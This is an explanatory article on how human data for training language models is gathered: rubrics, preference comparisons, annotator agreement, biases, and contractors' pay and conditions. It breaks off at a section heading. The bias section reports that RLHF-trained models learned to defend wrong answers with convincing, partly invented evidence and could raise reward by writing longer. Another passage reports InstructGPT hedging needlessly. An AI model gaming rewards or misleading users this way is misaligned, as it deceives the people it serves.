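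The claim that a small set of examples is enough is therefore fairly well supported for tone, format and ordinary requests, but much less so for difficult skills. Most of the newer experiments use machine-written examples, so they provide only indirect evidence about human-written ones. A developer paying people to write general demonstrations would still do better to spend the money on varied, checked examples than on tens of thousands of similar answers.

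### What writers supply in 2026

By 2023, Llama 2 could match many of its annotators on ordinary requests, so developers now pay people mainly to work on tasks that models still get wrong. Besides writing professional answers, Dzieza found workers doing several other jobs. Some write "stumpers", requests that make the current model fail. Others explain each step towards an ideal answer in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. In one kind of project, a team of professionals spends days inventing the emails, meeting notes and forecasts of a fictional company, and another team uses them to set tasks that the model can't complete.

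Many of these jobs involve a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for grading an answer to a given prompt. A program can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what makes this kind of work good. One worker interviewed by Dzieza started on a project where hundreds of people wrote a realistic prompt, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of criteria. Each task took hours. Other workers grade the rubrics. A screenwriter, in an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), describes typing rubrics into a spreadsheet-like database and queuing on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

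This invented example has the kind of rubric a doctor might write. The prompt is "My six-week-old has a temperature of 38.5°C. Can I give her paracetamol and wait until morning?"

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Tells the parent to get medical help now | +10 |
| Explains that fever at this age can be a sign of serious infection | +4 |
| Advises against paracetamol unless a doctor recommends it | +3 |
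| Names an emergency sign, such as difficulty breathing | +3 |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −10 |

Suppose the model answers, "Take her to hospital now, because a fever at this age can mean a serious infection." That answer earns 14 of the 20 available points, or 0.7. An answer that recommends giving a small dose, waiting overnight and calling an ambulance if she struggles to breathe scores −7. The doctor used medical knowledge to choose the criteria and their weights. Another AI model can then mark the answers, since each criterion is close to a yes-or-no question.

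This is why developers can reuse a rubric in a way they can't reuse a demonstration. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, and the same rubric can grade each one, even if the wording is new or the model has changed since the doctor wrote the rubric. Developers can also repeat a demonstration (LIMA's training made 15 passes over its examples), but every pass teaches the same answer, and supervised fine-tuning gives the model no feedback on its own attempts.

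A written answer can be reused for grading if a judge model compares new answers with it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training with rubrics did as well as this approach or better, and significantly better than asking a judge for a single overall rating.

One rubric can be used to grade many answers. In one experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on 321 prompts, each with a rubric of about seven expert-checked criteria on average. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt in each of five passes, so each rubric was used to grade about 40 answers. Grading all of the roughly 12,800 answers cost about $12.

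The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell, so reuse has limits. The starting score also left little room for improvement. If all eight answers meet every criterion, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from comparing them, which is one reason developers ask for prompts that the model fails. A mistake in a rubric also affects every answer graded with it, so paying a second expert to check the rubric can be worthwhile.

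## How are preference judgements collected, and how far can they be trusted?

Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2 but collected more than 1.4 million preference comparisons. Each comparison records one person's judgement of two answers, so its value depends on how the developer asked the question and whether other people would have made the same choice. Developers can greatly increase agreement between annotators by checking and filtering their work, but this does little to correct mistakes that most people make, such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident.

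### Choices, grades, ratings and rankings

Developers ask for judgements in four main formats.

| Format | What the annotator does | What one item yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two answers | One comparison |
| Graded preference | Picks the better answer and says how much better it is | One comparison with a strength |
| Rating | Scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 7 | One score, which the developer can compare with other answers' scores |
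| Ranking | Puts K answers in order | K(K − 1)/2 overlapping comparisons |

Developers differ on whether to allow ties. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, let annotators choose among three strengths of preference for either answer, or mark both as too bad to compare. They left out "equally good" so that annotators would look harder for small differences.

Grades also let a developer give clear preferences more weight in training. If m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the loss for a pair becomes

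$$-m \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

so a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, this raised a reward model's score from 91.5% to 92.7% on RewardBench, a test of about 3,000 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Touvron and colleagues instead required a wider gap between the two scores when the preference was stronger, and gained about half a point on Meta's own test. These are small gains, but a grade costs the annotator little once she has read both answers.

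### What an hour of judging yields

The number of comparisons an annotator makes per hour depends heavily on how much they have to read. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) used deliberately difficult requests with long answers, and simply choosing between two answers took 419 seconds, a rate of about nine choices an hour. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, or 12 to 360 pairs an hour.

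Since reading takes so long, it can make sense to ask annotators for more feedback once they have finished reading. In the study of difficult requests, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked needed only 455 seconds per item. An AI model then rewrote each disliked passage, and the original and rewritten answers formed an extra pair. This produced an average of 10.4 pairs per item, or about 82 an hour, though only one pair per item records a direct choice between the two original answers.

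Comparing answers isn't always faster than rating them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about ten seconds per judgement, and comparisons had no significant speed advantage. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the task and expect comparisons to save more time when judging takes more thought.

Comparisons do avoid the problem of people using the same rating scale differently. When experts judged aesthetic quality for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of each expert's scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts' rankings agreed more when they compared items in pairs.

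Ranking appears to give the most comparisons for the reading involved, but many of those comparisons follow from the others. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons, yet if an annotator puts A above B, B above C and C above D, those three judgements determine the other three. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, of which the eight between neighbouring answers determine the other 28. Each of the nine answers also appears in eight comparisons, so misreading one answer can make all eight wrong.

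There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information (log₂ 362,880). Separate choices between each of the 36 possible pairs could carry up to 36 bits. For four answers, the limits are about 4.6 and 6 bits. Ranking nine answers can still yield about two bits per answer read, compared with half a bit for a single pair, but all of this information concerns one prompt and comes from one person. Meta chose pairs for Llama 2 mainly because they let it cover a wider range of prompts.

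### Do ratings and choices give the same result?

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate Alpaca's answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to choose between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. They turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. The two methods gave the same result for only about 41% of 500 pairs.

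| Result | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both methods favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both methods gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One method gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The methods favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement involves ties, so it is less serious than it sounds. When both methods produced a winner, they picked the same answer about two-thirds of the time. People using the same method agreed about as often, so much of the inconsistency could be ordinary disagreement between people. The difference in method probably contributed too. In one example, the people choosing preferred a dense answer to a dull one, while the people rating marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions.

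Ratings and choices match much better when several people judge each pair. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated both answers and then chose between them, and the researchers combined the three most similar judgements. The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But rating first may have encouraged annotators to make choices that matched their ratings. Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, so choices can show differences that are too small for a five-point scale.

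Reward models trained on ratings and on choices performed almost equally well when the prompts and answers were the same. On RewardBench, the best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0%, and the best trained only on choices scored 92.7%. Training on ratings first and then on graded choices raised the score to 93.7%.

The format of the judgements matters more when a developer evaluates the finished assistant. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices between answers and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people chose between these answers and text-davinci-003's, the choice-trained model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points with the choice-trained model and 5 with the ratings-trained one. A developer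 that trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate its progress.

### How Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, and two variants of the model answered it with different settings for randomness, which made the answers more varied. The annotator picked one answer and graded it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Many prompts continued a conversation, and the average comparison included 3.9 turns.

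Meta had annotators judge helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, because good instructions for making a bomb could be helpful without being safe. For safety, annotators concentrated on prompts designed to provoke a bad answer, and recorded which answers were safe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Of the remaining pairs, both answers were safe in 47%, neither was safe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%.

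The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches:

| Batch | Comparisons | Average answer length (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 234 |

The batches grew as Meta brought in more annotators and the annotators became faster. Meta asked for fairly simple prompts at first and harder ones later. It also kept updating the model that supplied the answers, so the comparisons stayed on-policy.

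### Why close calls became more common

Over the 14 weeks, the share of "negligibly better" and "unsure" judgements rose sharply, while the share of "significantly better" judgements fell. An early model might write one polite note to the neighbour and one that threatens to call the police, whereas a later model writes two polite notes and the annotator has to choose on tone or wording.

Preference judgements are much harder to learn from when the annotator sees little difference between the two responses. This table shows how often Meta's final helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice. Guessing would be right half the time.

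| Annotator's grade | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% |

Each further label was therefore probably worth less on average, just as Meta was buying the most. The last three batches contained 45% of all the comparisons. They still had some value, since the reward model's accuracy kept improving as Meta added data. A mistake also does little harm when two answers are close in quality and either would satisfy the user, and Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most.

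Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's preference model (their name for a reward model) similarly became less accurate when both answers were good. They suggest that good answers are harder to tell apart and that their data contained few of them. More such comparisons could fix the shortage, but wouldn't make good answers easier to tell apart. Harder prompts can help by making the model's answers differ again. Anthropic also dropped every comparison in which the annotator expressed the weakest possible preference.

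### Do comparisons work for another model?

Comparisons from one project can be a poor guide to judgements in another. Open Assistant's reward model predicted 53.8% of Meta's helpfulness judgements, barely better than guessing, while Meta's own model predicted 63.2%.

The data explains only part of the 9.4-point gap, because Open Assistant had built its reward model on a much smaller language model. GPT-4 got 58.6% right when Meta simply asked it to pick the better answer. A more capable model might therefore have closed about half the gap without training on any of Meta's comparisons.

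Meta, however, used open datasets, including Anthropic's, to train its first reward models while its own comparisons were still coming in. It kept some of this data in the final mixture because it saw no loss of accuracy and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit. Free comparisons are a sensible start for a project with little money, but judging by Open Assistant's 53.8%, they can't fully replace comparisons of the project's own answers.

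Changing the annotators seems to matter less than changing the model and the task. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on judgements from some of their annotators and tested them on judgements from the rest. Accuracy was 69.6% for these held-out annotators, compared with 72.4% for those whose judgements were in the training data.

### How often do annotators agree?

An *agreement rate* is how often two annotators give the same judgement on the same item. Published rates for preference judgements are mostly between 60% and 80%, but they measure different things.

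| Data | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | Annotators who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Separately hired annotators who took no screening test | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% |
| *Peering Through Preferences* | One person and the majority of three others, with ties allowed | 62.7% |

These agreement rates aren't good evidence that OpenAI's annotators were better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic measured agreement between its researchers and the workers, not among the workers, and on only about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspect that these comparisons were unusually difficult, because their preference model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

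Anthropic also chose its workers differently, by spot-checking how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were. It let them decide what "helpful" meant. The researchers hoped that varied data from many people would be as good an investment as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. OpenAI did screen workers for agreement, but those it hired without the screening test agreed with one another more often than those who had passed it.

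People don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which was also an option. The sample is small and the task was unusually personal (how an assistant should use what it remembers about someone), but the result suggests that 73% agreement between different people is quite good.

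### How HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 raised agreement

NVIDIA used stricter quality control for its HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 annotators in the US through the data vendor Scale AI. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Each answer had an average of 3.41 raters.

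The researchers and the vendor clarified the guidelines as problems came up, such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Each annotation went through at least two human reviews. The vendor removed the work of annotators whom it didn't trust or who often disagreed with others. The final dataset excluded about half of all annotations.

The HelpSteer papers measure agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For a choice between two equally likely answers, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

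| Dataset | At first | After quality control or removing outliers | Final data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence ratings | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.843 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | – | – | 0.890 |

The rise in kappa overstates how much the annotators improved, because NVIDIA's filtering would raise agreement even if nobody judged more carefully. For each pair of answers, NVIDIA kept only the three judgements closest to one another, and it discarded the pair if even those differed widely. For example, if four people gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so NVIDIA would discard the pair.

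HelpSteer2-Preference lost 10% of its pairs this way. NVIDIA didn't train on another 22% either, because their average preference rounded to zero (as it does for −1, −1 and 1). The final kappa of 0.878 was therefore measured on pairs that people found fairly easy to judge.

Even so, the stricter procedure seems to have produced better training data. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 73.9% after training on Anthropic's 2022 data, which has roughly ten times as many pairs. Training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer, gave 66.1%. The answers judged for HelpSteer2 were also newer and better, so the improvement can't all be attributed to quality control.

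*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. They could search the internet but not use AI tools. There is no figure for annotator agreement before filtering, so it's unclear how much the specialists' expertise contributed.

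Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear judgements, while those from Translated, the vendor for languages other than English, tended to hedge. This may reflect differences in prompt difficulty or in how the vendors trained their annotators.

### What repeated judgements buy

A simple calculation shows what a second or third opinion is worth. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that every annotator picks it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

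$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If annotators are equally accurate and make errors independently, 73% agreement between two of them implies that each is right with probability p of about 0.84. A majority of three is right if all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.93.

| Agreement | Accuracy of one label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
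| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% | 98% |

Three judgements cost three times as much as one, but a developer can save money by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. This gives the same majority verdict as asking all three every time. With 73% agreement between the first two, it takes an average of 2.27 judgements per pair.

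For training, labelling new pairs may still be better than labelling the same pairs again. A developer with 3,000 judgements could label 1,000 pairs three times, with about 70 errors, or 3,000 pairs once, with about 480. Under the same assumptions, the larger set carries about 1,090 bits of information and the smaller one about 640. Random errors partly cancel out in training, and the larger set can also cover more prompts. However, Wang and colleagues found in early tests for HelpSteer2 that agreement between annotators was crucial for training.

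Collecting more than one label per comparison is more clearly worthwhile for a test set. Even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of single labels, so some of the mistakes counted against Meta's model, which scored 63.2%, may have been the annotators'.

The weakest assumption is that every pair is equally hard. Suppose half the pairs are coin flips and annotators agree on 96% of the rest. Overall agreement is still 73%, but a single label is now right only 74% of the time, and a majority of three raises this to just 75%. Extra votes barely improve the labels on clear pairs and can't help with the coin flips. Real data lies somewhere between equal difficulty and this worse case, and the rise in close calls during Llama 2's data collection suggests that it moves towards the worse case as a model improves.

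Annotators also differ in skill, which is a reason to weight their votes by reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this by estimating the true preferences from everyone's labels, using those estimates to judge how often each annotator is right, and repeating both steps until the results settle. It then drops pairs that look like ties.

A preference judgement may have no single right answer if different groups want different things. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on the same 10,461 pairs and found large disagreement on individual items. Few datasets allow such a check. HelpSteer2, for example, was published with combined scores and no record of who gave each rating.

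### Mistakes that annotators share

Annotators who make the same mistake agree, so shared errors can raise the agreement rate while lowering accuracy. If everyone prefers a confident but wrong answer on 10% of pairs, adding more votes can't raise accuracy above 90%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about working conditions. If a tight deadline, for example, affects everyone's judgement in the same way, quality control based on agreement won't remove the error.

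The order of the answers can also bias annotators in the same direction. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may tend to favour whichever answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomising the order stops such a tendency from favouring one model.

Evidence is mixed on whether annotators prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews several collections in which they tended to. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers were only slightly longer, and Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference. Even a slight bias can matter, because reinforcement learning amplifies it. If longer answers score a little higher, the model can keep raising its score by writing more. Correcting for length also has drawbacks, since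 some questions need a long answer. In one experiment covered by *Reward Bias Substitution*, balancing the lengths in the data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

**Style.** *compar:IA* (2026), a report on a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that users may favour answers that sound more confident or conversational, or that have more emojis. It also suggests that a fast reply may seem more reliable. Lambert, however, suspects that users may think newer models less intelligent if they reply too quickly. He also describes prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much.

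Style does the most damage when it hides a factual error. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", but they still often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The preference model trained on their choices showed a similar weakness in one test, where it strongly preferred a detailed but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections to an admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both answers, however, and these may have been unlike anything in the model's training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which RLHF raised people's approval of models' answers but barely changed how often they were correct. The models learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented.

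Earlier research on Anthropic's data found that people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined that dataset and two others and found a weaker effect. Preferred answers were somewhat more approving on average, but the largest differences often occurred when agreeing with the user was appropriate.

The risk that annotators will favour flattering answers may depend on who writes the prompt. John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, has asked whether different people should write the prompts and judge the answers. Llama 2's annotators did both, so they could prefer an answer because it agreed with them. InstructGPT's annotators mostly judged answers to customers' prompts, which gave them less reason to favour flattery, but they had to guess what the customer wanted.

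## Who does the work, and what are they paid?

About 40 contractors wrote and ranked the answers for InstructGPT. By the summer of 2026, the data vendor Mercor alone was paying 30,000 contractors, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (Kelley, 2026), a New York Times article. Many of the newer workers are lawyers, doctors, engineers or writers, and adverts typically offer them $35 to $150 an hour. Their actual earnings are harder to establish, because the work often stops without warning and some of their hours are unpaid.

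### How the workforce changed

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI. It kept the group small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the task full-time. Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and 17 had a university degree, though none had a doctorate. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

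Seventeen of the 19 also agreed that their pay was fair, and nobody disagreed. This is only mildly reassuring, because fewer than half of the team replied and the survey came from the company that gave them work.

AI companies also sent labelling work to larger outsourcing firms with staff in lower-income countries. For example, San Francisco-based Sama employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for Google, Meta and Microsoft.

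Once models could handle ordinary requests, developers needed professionals who could judge specialist work. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment company that matched foreign engineers with technology firms. According to Dzieza, it switched to training data because so many AI developers asked it to find professionals. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees, but that figure probably includes everyone who has signed up, since Mercor has about 30,000 people active in a week. Surge AI advertises that its workers include Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians.

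Some of the jobs require very specific expertise. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) lists recent Mercor adverts for a physicist specialising in general relativity and a doctor who knows Rwanda's primary care system. Generalists still do some of the work. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

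Many of the professionals have few better options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a mix of laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, new graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings. In August 2025, the careers site Handshake, which also recruits AI trainers, had over 16% fewer job adverts than a year earlier and 26% more applications per advert. With so many applicants, a vendor can easily replace anyone who leaves.

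### What OpenAI's Kenyan labellers earned

The best-documented wages are for labelling harmful text. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME (Perrigo, 2023), found that Sama's workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. From November 2021, about three dozen people read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that could filter such text out of ChatGPT's answers and future training data. These workers did not teach ChatGPT which answers to prefer, although people often cite their wages as the pay for its human feedback.

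Perrigo saw payslips and interviewed four of the workers. The most junior labellers had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month, plus about $70 because the material was so explicit. They could take home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour.

Sama disputed several of these figures:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
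| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Available at any time, individually or in groups |

The quota the workers described allowed two to four minutes for a passage that could run to more than 1,000 words, while the quota Sama described allowed nearly eight. All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. Sama said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

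Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Most of the labellers moved to other projects that did not pay the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs.

### Advertised rates in late 2026

The median advertised rate on the job board AITraining.jobs was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). The board may earn a commission when someone signs up through one of its links, so it benefits from making the work look attractive, but it takes the rates from adverts on the vendors' own sites.

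The site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for coding. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, covers jobs open to US residents and gives $90 for maths and science, and the same for red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful or wrong answers).

Rates differ much more between vendors. Among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying vendor for the typical kind of work advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Gaps within single professions are also large, though the figures below may include jobs in different countries.

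| Profession | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10.0 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates may exaggerate how much pay varies for most applicants. In maths and science, four vendors (Alignerr, AfterQuery, IXO and micro1) advertise between $90 and $114, while Invisible advertises $37. Jobs within a profession may also differ, since "Medicine and nursing" could cover both a surgeon who writes difficult cases and a nurse who checks simple answers. Even so, a lawyer or accountant would benefit from comparing several vendors before accepting an offer.

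The rates that make headlines are well above these medians. PYMNTS reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg found adverts offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers and $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics. A February column in Advisor Perspectives is titled *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

### What workers report earning

An advertised hourly rate applies only to the hours a vendor counts, and the vendor may offer few of them. Kelley reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At $50 an hour, that would be roughly 2.7 hours of paid work a day, or about 19 hours a week if Mercor pays out the same amount every day.

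A few highly paid specialists could raise this average considerably. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

Rates can also fall once someone has started. A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya first saw an advert for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. Her third project for Mercor was almost the same as her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find requests that the model failed, with no extra time. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands grew while the time limits and pay shrank.

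Unpaid time reduces the real rate further. Suppose a worker earns $50 an hour for ten hours, but also spends two unpaid hours reading instructions and three unpaid hours waiting at the computer for tasks. She has earned $500 for 15 hours, or about $33 an hour, though the vendor's records would still show $50.

### Cancelled projects, monitoring and unpaid work

Katya, who had been saving for the deposit on a flat, had worked on her first project for two days when it stopped. A few days later, a manager announced that it was over. On her second project, managers would announce new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone raced to complete as many as possible before they ran out. A screenwriter in Dzieza's article heard for five weeks that a project was about to start. When it did, it had more requirements and a shorter time limit.

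At Mercor, a program called Insightful recorded exactly how long people worked and monitored what they did on their computers. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Chris, a television writer, was so worried about losing the work that he read instructions with the program switched off. When a task took longer than the limit, he stopped the timer and finished it without pay.

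The data companies told Dzieza that they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop people using AI to do the work. AI use is a problem for them, but the software didn't solve it in the cases he describes. The retail specialist turned Insightful off before asking ChatGPT for help. Chris's recorded hours were also too low, which could make an unrealistic time limit look achievable.

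Tight time limits also apply outside Mercor. In 2025, *The Guardian* interviewed people who rated answers from Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic. According to a summary in *Human Resources Director*, one rater at first had 30 minutes, then 15, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Another had ten minutes per task and had to flag violent and sexual material, which her job description hadn't mentioned. Someone can read 500 words in ten minutes but may not have time to check every fact, so the rating partly reflects how accurate the answer looks.

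*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a 2025 report by the Communications Workers of America, a US trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity. In it, workers complain of low wages, waiting for work, unpaid training and sudden loss of access, but they also value how flexible and accessible the work is. Futurism cites the union's research as finding that 22% of the workers had experienced homelessness. A union survey may attract people with bad experiences, so the figure probably isn't a reliable estimate for the whole workforce, and it is weak evidence about the circumstances of a lawyer earning $141 an hour.

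In the US, minimum-wage and overtime laws generally protect employees but not independent contractors, so vendors generally don't have to pay contractors for time spent waiting. A worker's legal status depends partly on how much control the company has over the work, so close monitoring could weaken a vendor's claim that its workers are independent contractors.

European workers have also challenged the monitoring. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under EU data protection law. It alleges that Outlier, Scale's platform for AI trainers, lets other companies track the trainers, and that Scale failed to answer requests for their data. Euronews covered the allegations in *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026).

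### Whose preferences does the data record?

A reward model learns to predict the choices of the people who judged the answers. If they had been different people, or had followed different instructions, the assistant might behave differently. Ouyang and colleagues are unusually direct about this in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?" They write that InstructGPT learned the preferences of a specific group, and not "human values" in any broader sense. Several groups influenced the result:

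- **The contractors** wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. They were mostly English speakers in the US or Southeast Asia, doing a paid job.
- **OpenAI's researchers** wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.
- **OpenAI's customers** supplied most of the prompts, and so decided which kinds of request the model practised. Some were building products for other people, whose interests may have differed from theirs.
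- **OpenAI's staff** were the first people on the waiting list for access, which tilted the early customers towards their own contacts.

The instructions given to contractors probably affected the model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result, followed by a discussion of the cannonball's size and weight. The pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their instruction to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The instruction was sensible, but the contractors may have applied it too widely, and the reward model then learned to do the same.

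It is less clear how much the choice of people matters. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of contractors whose judgements they hadn't trained on nearly as accurately as those of contractors whose judgements they had. But all these contractors were on the same team, had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions. The result shows that one member of such a team can substitute for another, but not that retired people in Brazil or nurses in Nigeria would have made the same choices.

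Even if the annotators were perfectly representative, the usual training method would favour the majority. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a certain kind of question and 30% prefer a gentle one. The reward model fits these judgements best when it scores the blunt answer about 0.85 higher, since σ(0.85) is about 0.7. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards blunt answers for everyone, including the people who prefer gentle ones. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people an answer affects most, for example when a text concerns a minority group, and training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups.

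Hiring professionals changes whose judgement the assistant learns, but it is still the judgement of a particular group. A doctor's idea of good advice depends on where she trained and which treatments her patients can get, which may be why someone wanted a doctor who knows Rwandan clinics. InstructGPT's contractors could ask the researchers what they wanted, but because of secrecy, the workers Dzieza interviewed usually knew their customer only as "the client" and had to guess what the project was for. When the instructions are unclear, they have to rely on their own taste or their manager's.

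A developer could find out where its annotators disagree by having several people from different backgrounds judge the same answers and recording who made each judgement. OpenAI mostly had one contractor label each comparison because hiring more would have cost too much.

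## What does it cost to commission a dataset?

Besides annotators' hourly pay, a developer commissioning human data pays for the vendor's recruiting, training and review, for work it later throws away, and for its own staff to prepare for the data and check it. A small contract for preference comparisons costs about $500,000, and a dataset the size of InstructGPT's would cost roughly the same at $40 an hour. Published prices for a single judgement run from $0.10 to $1.55, but they understate the usual cost of human data because most cover little besides the annotator's time on a quick task.

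### A purchase from start to finish

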